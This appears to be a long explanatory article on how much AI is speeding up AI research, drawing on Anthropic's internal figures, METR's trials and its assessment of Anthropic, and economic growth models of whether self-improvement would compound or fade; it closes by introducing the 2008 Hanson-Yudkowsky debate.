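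The games are small, and two of them had only five fixed test tasks each, so individual results may not be reliable. The ladder also measures only the agents the process produces, so it doesn't show whether their improvers got better. A ladder for improvers would give each one a fresh agent in an unfamiliar field and measure how much it improved that agent, as HyperAgents did with mathematics grading.

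## How much does AI already speed up the building of AI?

The loops in these experiments are small, and nearly all of them changed only the code around a model. The loop that produces the models themselves runs through AI companies, where people and AI agents work together. Their work has roughly four parts. Models now write most of the code and are very strong at running experiments that somebody has already specified, but people still choose many of the experiments and set nearly all of the research direction.

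### Writing code

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

Some of this work is difficult. After a routine upgrade, tens of thousands of Anthropic's training jobs began crashing. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little else. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging option that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix, all in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two or three days. On open-ended problems like this one, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, 50 percentage points more than six months earlier. (Another copy of Claude judged which attempts had succeeded.)

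But Anthropic says the eightfold increase in merged code almost certainly overstates the gain in engineers' productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Coding is also only part of the job. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, calculated what the figure would imply for *uplift*, the factor by which AI multiplies researchers' useful work. In one of its models, research output is the product of coding and other work, each raised to a power equal to its share of working time before AI. If coding took half the time, eight times as much code multiplies research output by 8^0.5, or about 2.8. If coding took 30% of the time, research output is multiplied by about 1.9.

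METR's calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. If a line is now worth half as much, an eightfold increase in code counts as fourfold, and the uplift falls from 2.8 to 2. The assumption gets harder to believe as the amount of code grows, because somebody has to read it. Anthropic found that human review became a bottleneck, so it now has Claude check every change first. A test on past changes found that this check would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of Anthropic's website.

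### Why people overestimate their own gains

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. By October, staff who voted in informal polls on the company's chat system estimated that they produced about 12 times as much with the best internal model.

METR had already found that people are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their work. In a trial in early 2025, it had 16 experienced programmers list 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they put the reduction at 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer.

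That trial used the tools of early 2025, so it is weak evidence of how much AI helps now. METR started a larger trial that August, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning programmers and 4% for the new ones, but both confidence intervals include zero.

These estimates are probably too low, because by then many programmers didn't want to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take twenty. As a result, the trial missed many of the tasks where AI helps most. Some programmers also worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard to say how long either task had taken. METR thinks that by early 2026 AI was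 speeding programmers up, but it considers its data very weak evidence of how much.

People may also report how much faster AI makes their work when what matters is how much more value they produce. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But nobody would have spent four years on it, so it was worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time. For this reason, METR (2026) asks about speed and value separately in its survey. It also warns that people have trouble answering complicated questions about quantities.

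Surveys can also be poorly designed or summarised. METR (2026) criticised a survey in Anthropic's February 2026 report on its models' risks for its small sample, its coarse answer options and a summary that counted a missing answer as a "no".

*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, explains that a fourfold uplift would require AI to help Anthropic as much as letting every technical employee work four hours for each hour that passed, including time spent thinking and in meetings. Redwood Research thought this very unlikely. Anthropic also expects the true figure in March was somewhat below four.

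### Running experiments that someone else has set

Anthropic gives every new model the same test. The model receives code that trains a small AI system and must make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of checks. It rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

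Anthropic warns against reading the figure of 52 as a speed-up of real training, because the result depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was. The comparison between models is more informative. In less than a year, Claude's results went from slightly below what a skilled person achieves in a working day to far above it.

In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe an agent in which Gemini models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score each version, and the best versions go into the prompts for the next round. The agent found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Google now uses this rule, which recovers on average 0.7% of the company's computing resources. The agent also found a 23% speedup for a routine used in Gemini's training, which cut the total training time by 1%.

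Amdahl's law explains the difference between 23% and 1%. A routine that runs 1.23 times as fast takes about 19% less time. If that saves 1% of total training time, the routine took up only about 5% of it. The loop is real, since a Gemini model helped speed up the training of Gemini models. But the gain was small, and Novikov and colleagues note that each turn of the loop took months. Models have improved much since then, so similar agents may now find more.

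In both cases, people had decided what to optimise, and a computer could quickly check the result. Much of the work of running experiments is like this.

### Choosing the next experiment

In a project published in April 2026, Anthropic let Claude agents choose their own experiments to find out how well a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. This matters for safety because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The project measured success by how much of the gap a method closed between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. If these were 60% and 80%, for example, a method that brought the strong model to 70% would have closed half the gap.

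Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents proposed and tested ideas, shared their findings with one another, and recovered 97% of the gap. They worked for 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of compute.

The comparison isn't quite fair to the researchers, since two people working for a week put in perhaps 80 hours, a tenth of the agents' total. But a company can run agents in parallel far more easily than it can hire, so the extra hours are part of the agents' advantage. A more serious problem is that the agents' method didn't transfer well to models of the size that Anthropic sells. The method worked on the measure the agents were given, and people had chosen both the measure and the problem.

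Anthropic also tested Claude on smaller research decisions. In records of its researchers' sessions with Claude from January to March 2026, it found 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. Various Claude models saw only the session up to that point and suggested a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. It rated the model's step better 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, and 64% of the time for Claude Mythos Preview.

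Researchers are easier to beat at moments when they are known to have made a mistake than in general. Anthropic therefore repeated the test with 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and the models won only about 20% of the time. If these rates held for all decisions, the model that scored 64% on the first test would match the researchers overall only if about two-thirds of their decisions were poor, which is unlikely for experienced researchers. With 129 cases in the first test, each score could also be off by about eight points. Still, the models faced the same cases, so the rise from 51% to 64% suggests that their research judgement is improving.

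### Setting the direction

Anthropic thinks the main advantage people still have is deciding which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. It has no test for this like the one for training code, but it has estimated how much of its work still depends on people. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking the share of AI research and development that AI does, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its compute.

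A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), explains how Anthropic measured the first of these:

1. It sampled about 15,000 tasks from the work records, chat messages and other documents of July 2026.
2. It sorted them into a tree of 542 kinds of task, 378 of them at the most detailed level.
3. Claude looked into how people did each kind of task and what part AI played in it.
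4. A separate Claude rated each one on a scale from AL0 to AL5, which Epoch AI had proposed. At AL0, AI plays no part. At AL4, AI does most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL5, no person is involved.

Anthropic estimated that Claude led about 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the August work. None of the work reached AL5.

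Claude models made these ratings of Claude's own contribution, and the ratings may be too generous or too harsh. The 26% is the share of the work that Claude led, not a speed-up. If that share took people no time and everything else took as long as before, the whole would go only 1.35 times faster by Amdahl's law (1/0.74). The actual speed-up could be larger, because Claude also helped with most of the rest, or smaller, because supervising takes time and experiments still need compute.

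### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR sent a team into Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much faster the models themselves are improving, which none of these figures shows. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, interviewed around fifteen staff and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

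The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR's best estimate is that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post that redraws METR's graph, gives the new trend as 29 points a year, which would make the old one about 15.

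That interval understates the uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the interval reflects only how precisely METR knows each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or how to calculate the index. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about task difficulty, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

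The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR gives two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, in which case some of the recent acceleration isn't real. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, so that combining models from different companies distorts the comparison.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding the newest unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. The unreleased models also make it hard to argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos, a larger kind of model, and then continued at its old pace, as one could from the public models alone. But dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before also fits the data well.

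Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times, and not everyone on the team agreed. The judgement covers only well-specified tasks, which a computer or a model can grade, and may not extend to messier work. Models also now score so highly on many of Anthropic's benchmarks that further gains are hard to measure.

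### The redactions

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) before publication. The report states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including intermediate measurements from training, estimates of how fast Anthropic's algorithms were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers speed up. Anthropic allowed METR to describe in general terms what was missing.

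Outsiders can therefore check the 1.9 figure, which comes from the index, but not the reasoning that led METR to trust it. METR acknowledges that readers have to rely on its judgement more than it would like. It also notes that it could lose future access if it criticises redactions, a conflict of interest that any evaluator in its position would have. METR's own information was limited too, because it didn't try out the unreleased models and Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how the company divides its compute between safety and capabilities.

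In August, Anthropic's public risk report put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two, but left out how close to two the estimate was. Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

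### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

An AI company can speed up for many reasons, such as hiring, buying more chips or finding a better training method. METR guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the causes simply add up and the overall pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. METR thinks other factors mattered much more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes the 80% as tentative, and the evidence for it is among the material that Anthropic removed.

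Interviewees gave METR different explanations for the acceleration. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that with AI they now try far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. Anthropic's staff had no agreed view. METR is confident only that faster growth in the compute used to train the models doesn't explain the acceleration.

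Compute for experiments is a separate matter. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more compute to test their ideas. Tadepalli uses a formula in which progress in software is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

If AI triples the useful labour and the company triples its experiment compute to match, progress also triples. The extra labour alone would have raised progress to only 1.8 times its original rate (3^0.55), a gain of 0.8 out of 2.0, or about 40%. Tadepalli puts AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration at under half. Whether this contradicts METR depends partly on what counts as a cause. If the company bought the compute because AI had made its researchers faster, AI is still indirectly responsible. Either way, better AI would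 have achieved much less without the money for more chips.

The blogger nostalgebraist suggests a different cause in a late-2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). Progress at the frontier roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when OpenAI introduced models that reason at length before answering. Coding agents were too weak then to explain the change, which probably came from the new training method, large-scale reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024 but showed one of about the same size in late 2025, so Anthropic may simply have had the same one-off improvement a year later.

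This is a good objection to treating the index alone as evidence that AI is speeding up research. Both explanations predict a single change of slope followed by a fairly straight line, which matches the public data so far. A line that kept getting steeper would favor the AI explanation, since a new training method can be adopted only once. METR's view that AI became the main cause during 2026 may answer the objection, but outsiders can't judge that without the redacted evidence. A swap test would be better evidence still, giving two equally good teams the same compute, letting one use the AI models of 2025 and the other those of 2026, and comparing the models they built. No company has published such a test, and it would be extremely expensive.

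### How a 12-fold uplift could double the pace

The staff polls put uplift at about 12, while METR found that progress had roughly doubled. METR treats the polls as very loose evidence, but the two figures don't necessarily conflict. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on this assessment, explains why doubling the overall pace would take a much larger uplift:

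1. Models improve through more training compute and through better algorithms. If each used to provide half of the progress, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2). If algorithms used to provide two-thirds, 2.5 times is enough.
2. Researchers need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, progress in algorithms grows with the square root of labour. Making it two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times the labour.
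3. Each new improvement is harder to find than the last. After some months at the faster pace, researchers have already used up the easier ideas, so keeping up that pace takes more labour still, perhaps ten times the original amount.

Cotra notes that this is surprisingly close to what Anthropic's staff reported. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the calculation assumes that AI caused nearly all of the doubling. If AI had raised the overall pace to only 1.4 times its old level, algorithms would have to improve 1.8 times as fast, which would take about three times as much labour (1.8² ≈ 3.2). That is closer to what Anthropic's staff said in March. The trials also give good reason to think that people tend to overstate their own speed.

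People are still part of the process, however large the speedup is. METR understands that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. But Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life", which METR took to mean that such contributions might come soon (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

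## Would the gains compound or fade?

People still steer the research at AI companies. If AI took over all of it, each improvement would give the company better researchers but also use up one of the easier ideas. Economists have a simple model for working out which effect is stronger.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates this question with imaginary AI researchers who each write one paper a month. At first the available chips can run only one of them. After two papers the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two. If the next doubling takes three papers, the pair finish in a month and a half, so progress speeds up. If it takes six, they need three months, so progress slows down. The tipping point is four papers, twice as many as the previous doubling took.

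### The growth model

Let *S* be the quality of the software, measured so that doubling *S* halves the compute needed for a given result. Then

growth rate of *S* = *c* × *R*^λ × *S*^(−β)

- *R* is research effort.
- λ measures how well extra effort adds up. If λ is 1, twice the effort gives twice the pace. If λ is 0.5, it gives only 1.41 times the pace, because researchers duplicate one another's work.
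- β measures how much harder ideas become to find. If β is 0.7, the same researchers make progress 38% more slowly each time the software doubles in quality.
- *c* is a constant that sets the units.

While people do the research, *R* depends on hiring. Once AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, better software lets those chips run more AI researchers, so *R* rises in proportion to *S*. The growth rate is then proportional to *S*^(λ − β), so growth speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller.

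If λ = 1 and β = 0.7, each doubling of *S* multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.3, or about 1.23, so the next doubling takes 19% less time.

Now suppose that research also needs experiments, and that fixed compute supplies half of the research input. *R* then rises only with the square root of *S*, and the exponent on *S* falls from 1 to 0.5, which is below 0.7. Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^(−0.2), or about 0.87, and the next one takes 15% longer. If the first doubling takes a year, the next few go like this:

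| Doubling | Months if AI labour is the only input | Months if fixed compute supplies half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 2 | 9.7 | 13.8 |
| 3 | 7.9 | 15.8 |
| 4 | 6.4 | 18.2 |
| 5 | 5.2 | 20.9 |
| Total | 41 | 81 |

If the doubling times kept shrinking in this way forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into 64 months. That can't happen because there is a limit to what a fixed set of chips can do, so β must rise at some point, though nobody knows how far off that point is.

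Fading progress can still be fast. Forethought gives an example where the first doubling takes a month and each later one takes 35% longer than the one before. The software becomes about 30 times better in a little under a year.

### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers can't easily measure λ and β separately, but they can estimate the ratio λ/β. This ratio, here called the return to research, is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. When AI labour is the only input, progress speeds up if the return is above 1. With λ = 1 and β = 0.7, the return is about 1.4.

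Forethought collected estimates from several kinds of software, most of them by Epoch AI:

| Kind of software | Central estimate of the return |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under constraints) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, by amount of data needed | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical constraints | 3.5 |

The figure for image recognition could plausibly range from 0.8 to 2.4. Forethought raises its overall estimate to roughly 1 to 4 because these studies leave out some improvements, such as better prompting and entirely new abilities. It then lowers the range to between 0.5 and 2 because the past gains came while researchers had more compute every year. Both adjustments are largely guesswork, and the final range has 1 near its middle.

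A newer estimate, Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), splits the feedback into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, how much of that work a unit of compute can do. An explosion needs both to improve. If AI becomes more efficient but people still have to do some of the tasks, those tasks eventually slow the rest. If AI learns to do more tasks but becomes no more efficient, the same compute is spread over more work.

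Tadepalli's central estimate of the return is 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. The efficiency figure is the ratio of two nearly equal growth rates. The compute needed for a given piece of work has been falling about 2.5-fold a year, while staff numbers at leading AI companies have been growing about 2.4-fold. A small error in either rate could push the figure below 1, and published estimates of efficiency growth differ by a factor of ten.

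When Tadepalli varied all the inputs across plausible ranges, both returns were above 1 in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns against treating this as the probability of an explosion. For one thing, the model leaves out the compute researchers need for experiments.

### How much is a better model worth?

Another approach is to ask whether better models have in fact raised research output by enough. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, look for a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress keeps speeding up without any more people or chips. Their calculation uses the Epoch Capabilities Index:

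1. Algorithms have been improving about threefold a year, while research inputs have also roughly tripled. So a doubling of research effort buys about one doubling of algorithmic efficiency.
2. A doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the index.
3. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must double research effort again. That works out at about 15% more research effort per point, compounding continuously.
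4. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. If the uplift has since risen to fourfold, as Anthropic's staff estimated, each point has been worth about 9%.

AI falls well short by this measure. For AI to pass, the uplift over those 16 points would have had to be almost twelvefold. The 9% is probably also too high, because people overestimate their own uplift and labour is only one input to research.

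The threshold is very uncertain, though. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research inputs still triple, a doubling of effort yields about 2.1 doublings of efficiency and the threshold drops to about 7% a point, which the same 9% would exceed. The threshold could also be higher than 15%, because research inputs may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

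Cunningham and colleagues expect each point to be worth more as models improve. The later staff polls don't obviously show this. Between March and October 2026, the uplift that Anthropic's staff reported went from about 4 to about 12. At the recent trend of 29 points a year, Anthropic's own version of the index would have risen by about 17 points over those months, so uplift would have grown by roughly 7% a point. The polls are very loose evidence, so the real figure could easily have risen.

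In a note on the paper, METR (2026) says the most uncertain relationship in the model is how better AI systems affect the rate of algorithmic progress. METR mentions several ways an acceleration could fade but doesn't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and says it can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

### Can labour replace compute?

The case in which compute supplies half of the research input assumes that enough extra labour can always make up for missing compute. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. It is exactly 1 in this case, but near zero for lorries and drivers, because extra drivers are no use without lorries.

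Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what an explosion requires when compute is fixed:

- If σ is above 1, AI labour can take over nearly all of the work, and λ has to be greater than β.
- If σ is 1, λ times labour's share of the input has to be greater than β.
- If σ is below 1, fixed compute puts a ceiling on research effort, however many AI researchers there are. Growth then keeps speeding up only if β is negative, which means that ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

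One estimate of σ is based on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between staff and compute from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies bought far more of it per researcher. Taken at face value, this gives a σ of 2.58, which would mean that labour and compute easily replace each other.

But the models grew too, and an experiment on a model nearly as large as the best one now takes far more compute than it used to. When Whitfill and Wu counted such experiments instead of raw compute, they found that the price of each one had risen faster than wages, yet the companies had spent a growing share of their money on them. This version gives a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that adding AI researchers without adding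 compute achieves nothing, like adding drivers without lorries.

So the same 27 data points support opposite answers. The data are also poor, because Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute at most of the companies and assumed it was always a third of training compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio was constant, but if it changed over the decade, the estimate near zero could be badly wrong.

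The main question is whether experiments have to be large. Forethought points out that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. AI researchers with plenty of time could also catch bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, or work on methods that need little compute, such as prompting.

Forethought also argues that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for every experiment, which is true for experiments of a fixed size. But an algorithm that halves the compute needed for a test also halves the compute needed for the model being tested. If the company uses the savings to build a more powerful model, it can run no more near-full-scale experiments than before.

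### Testing Cotra's inference

The compute question also affects how to read METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. Cotra infers from it that AI must be multiplying researchers' labour about tenfold, assuming that labour and experiment compute matter equally and allowing for the faster use of easy ideas.

The assumption of equal importance makes a large difference. Redwood Research prefers an exponent of 0.55 for labour, but considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. If algorithms have to improve 2.5 times as fast to double overall progress, the labour needed at the start is:

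| Exponent on labour | Labour needed |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.7 times |
| 0.55 | 5.3 times |
| 0.5 | 6.3 times |
| 0.3 | 21 times |

All these figures assume a σ of 1. With a σ of 0.5 and equal weights, even unlimited labour could only double the pace of algorithmic research, so a 2.5-fold speedup would be impossible without more compute. If AI labour caused most of the doubling, Anthropic can't have faced strong compute bottlenecks. But if the company also bought a lot more compute for experiments, the doubling is much weaker evidence about bottlenecks.

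Cotra's adjustment for harder ideas depends on how long the faster pace has lasted. Suppose software used to improve threefold a year and then improves 2.5 times as fast for three months. It ends up about 1.5 times as good as it would have been. With β = 0.7, keeping up the new pace then requires a third more research effort, on top of the usual growth in staff and compute. Since effort rises only with the square root of labour, this needs about 1.8 times as much labour. That raises the required increase in labour from 6.3-fold to 11-fold, close to Cotra's ten. After six months at the faster pace it would be 20-fold, and after a year over 60-fold.

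No one at Anthropic reports an uplift of 60. So either AI has been the main cause for only a few months, as METR also suspects, or its contribution is smaller than a full doubling, or the difficulty of finding new ideas is rising more slowly than β = 0.7 implies. The last possibility would make an explosion more likely.

Cotra's figure of ten and the staff's own figure of twelve also agree only if both mean the same thing. Cotra means ten times as much time for each researcher. That is worth much more than ten times as many staff, because ten people can't do one person's thinking ten times as fast. Redwood Research adds a third meaning, which is how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI. Someone answering a poll on a chat system could have had any of these in mind.

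Cotra also argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their forecasts after reading METR's findings. They now think AI systems will probably become such good researchers in 2027 that a company would choose them over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and thinks automated research will then fit a great deal of progress into a single year.

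All of this depends on the "if". A doubled pace doesn't show that λ is greater than β, since Anthropic was also hiring people and buying chips. The most relevant evidence is Lorica's report that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This gives some support to compounding, but a bottleneck that appears only when AI labour becomes very plentiful wouldn't be visible yet.

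### The case for fading

Thorstad's main objection is that good ideas become harder to find. Computer chips are the standard example. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated that doubling the density of a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Chip technology needed that much more effort just to keep improving at a steady pace, so anyone who predicts accelerating progress needs a very good explanation for it.

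But diminishing returns rule out an explosion only if they are steep enough. Over those same four decades, chip density doubled about 20 times, while research effort doubled about four times. That is a return of around five doublings of density per doubling of effort, in line with Forethought's estimate for the graphics chips used in AI. Ideas got much harder to find, but if denser chips had produced proportionately more chip researchers, progress would still have sped up.

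Thorstad's better argument is that exponential growth in things like chip density needn't bring exponential growth in intelligence. The Epoch index looks like an example. Each doubling of training compute adds about 4.5 points, so a model trained with a thousand times as much compute gains only about 45. But points on an index have no natural scale. If each point raises research output by the same percentage, steady growth in points means exponential growth in research output. The objection therefore depends on whether a point raises output by 15% or by less, and the evidence on that is weak.

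Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, puts more weight on compute and data. Much of the apparent cleverness may have come from having bigger computers to experiment on. Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding by Gundlach and others that algorithms have improved pretraining by about 2.5 times a year at the largest scale but only 1.5 times at small scale. If so, new ideas are partly ways to use compute that researchers didn't have before.

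As an extreme example, suppose capability equals training compute, *T*, multiplied by either *T* or the quality of the algorithms, *A*, whichever is smaller. If *T* is 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising *A* from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing until *T* increases. An automated laboratory could then make a huge number of discoveries and be unable to use most of them.

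The truth is presumably less extreme, since some improvements help small models. Forethought accepts that holding compute fixed could make returns diminish faster. This is one reason its range goes down to 0.5, and one reason historical estimates above 1 can't settle the dispute.

Cunningham and colleagues cite Erdil and two colleagues, among others, for the view that a shortage of good data could hold AI back. Filtering the web for better text gives a one-time gain. Making new exercises with reliable checks takes work, and for many subjects nobody knows how to do it well. The reply is that AI can help make the exercises, and that better algorithms get more out of the same data. This seems convincing for programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, but much less so for the judgement needed to run a research programme.

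Even a real acceleration may be temporary. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot quickly clears the low branches, but people have to pick the rest, so progress slows once the low branches are bare. A better robot can reach higher, so fast progress lasts only if the robot's reach grows fast enough.

Some tasks also have limited room for improvement. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a routine that already runs at half of a chip's theoretical speed, so it can get at most twice as fast on that chip. Agents have done very well at this kind of optimisation, but the limit on further gains is one reason to be cautious about extrapolating from those results.

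These arguments give good reason to think that automating research wouldn't cause an explosion by default, but they don't show that gains must fade, because each depends on a quantity that could be above or below a threshold.

### When the loop passes through the physical world

Some of the delay occurs even in pure software. Training a leading model can take months, and if every round of improvement needs a new model, each round takes at least that long. Forethought proposes using part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If algorithms become 30 times as efficient, a company could cut a two-month training run to 20 days and still have ten times as much effective compute for the new model. Training time would then slow an explosion without preventing it. This fails if the efficiency gains come only from ever larger runs.

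Progress in chips is harder to speed up than progress in software, because somebody has to make the chips, install them and connect the power. This slows the loop even though hardware research has had high returns. Forethought puts the historical return at about 7 for computer hardware and about 5 for graphics chips, though it thinks both may be somewhat too high. Nearly all the estimates for software are lower.

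Suppose a new generation of chips takes 12 months to design and six months to make and install, and each generation lets AI design the next one in half the time. The cycles then last 18 months, 12, nine, seven and a half, and so on, but never less than six. If each generation doubles the available compute, growth levels off at about fourfold a year. That is only a little faster than now. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity already doubles every seven months, mostly because companies are spending more. For growth to be much faster, AI would also have to improve manufacturing, or make each generation far better than the last.

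Better models also bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips, which help produce better models. This could stop the slowdown in the case where fixed compute supplies half of the research input. With λ = 1 and β = 0.7, each doubling of software quality would have to bring in about 32% more experiment compute. That is easy at today's pace, when both double in well under a year. If software started doubling every month, however, experiment compute would have to grow about 28-fold a year, and chip factories could not supply that much. A company could get a one-time increase by moving chips from serving customers to running experiments.

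The software loop could run ahead of the hardware loop for a while, but hardware would then limit how long it could continue. The hardware loop also depends on politics. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

*From AGI to Superintelligence*, from Situational Awareness, concludes that limited compute, the continuing need for people, and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas would not definitively slow progress. It predicts that superintelligence will solve robotics and then make dramatic advances across other sciences within years. Good robots would relieve a shortage of workers in laboratories and factories, but existing factories would have to build the first ones, and robots can't make the cells in an experiment divide faster.

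The minimum time for laboratory work depends on how many experiments must be done one after another. Suppose a project needs five rounds, each with two weeks in the laboratory and one week of analysis, for a total of 15 weeks. Instant analysis would cut this to ten weeks. An AI that chose its experiments well enough to need only two rounds would finish in six weeks, even if it analysed the results no faster than people do.

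## Does the loop need one general system?

The growth models treat research effort as a single quantity, whether it comes from one machine or ten thousand different programs. In practice, where the effort comes from could decide whether one project pulls far ahead or a whole industry improves together. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about this in a series of blog posts in late 2008, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

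### The 2008 debate

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. Toolmakers use tools, so tools can form cycles in which A helps people improve B, B helps them improve C, and C helps them improve A. UberTool thinks it has found a set of tools with an unusually strong cycle, and it plans to keep its improvements to itself until it can take over most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor.

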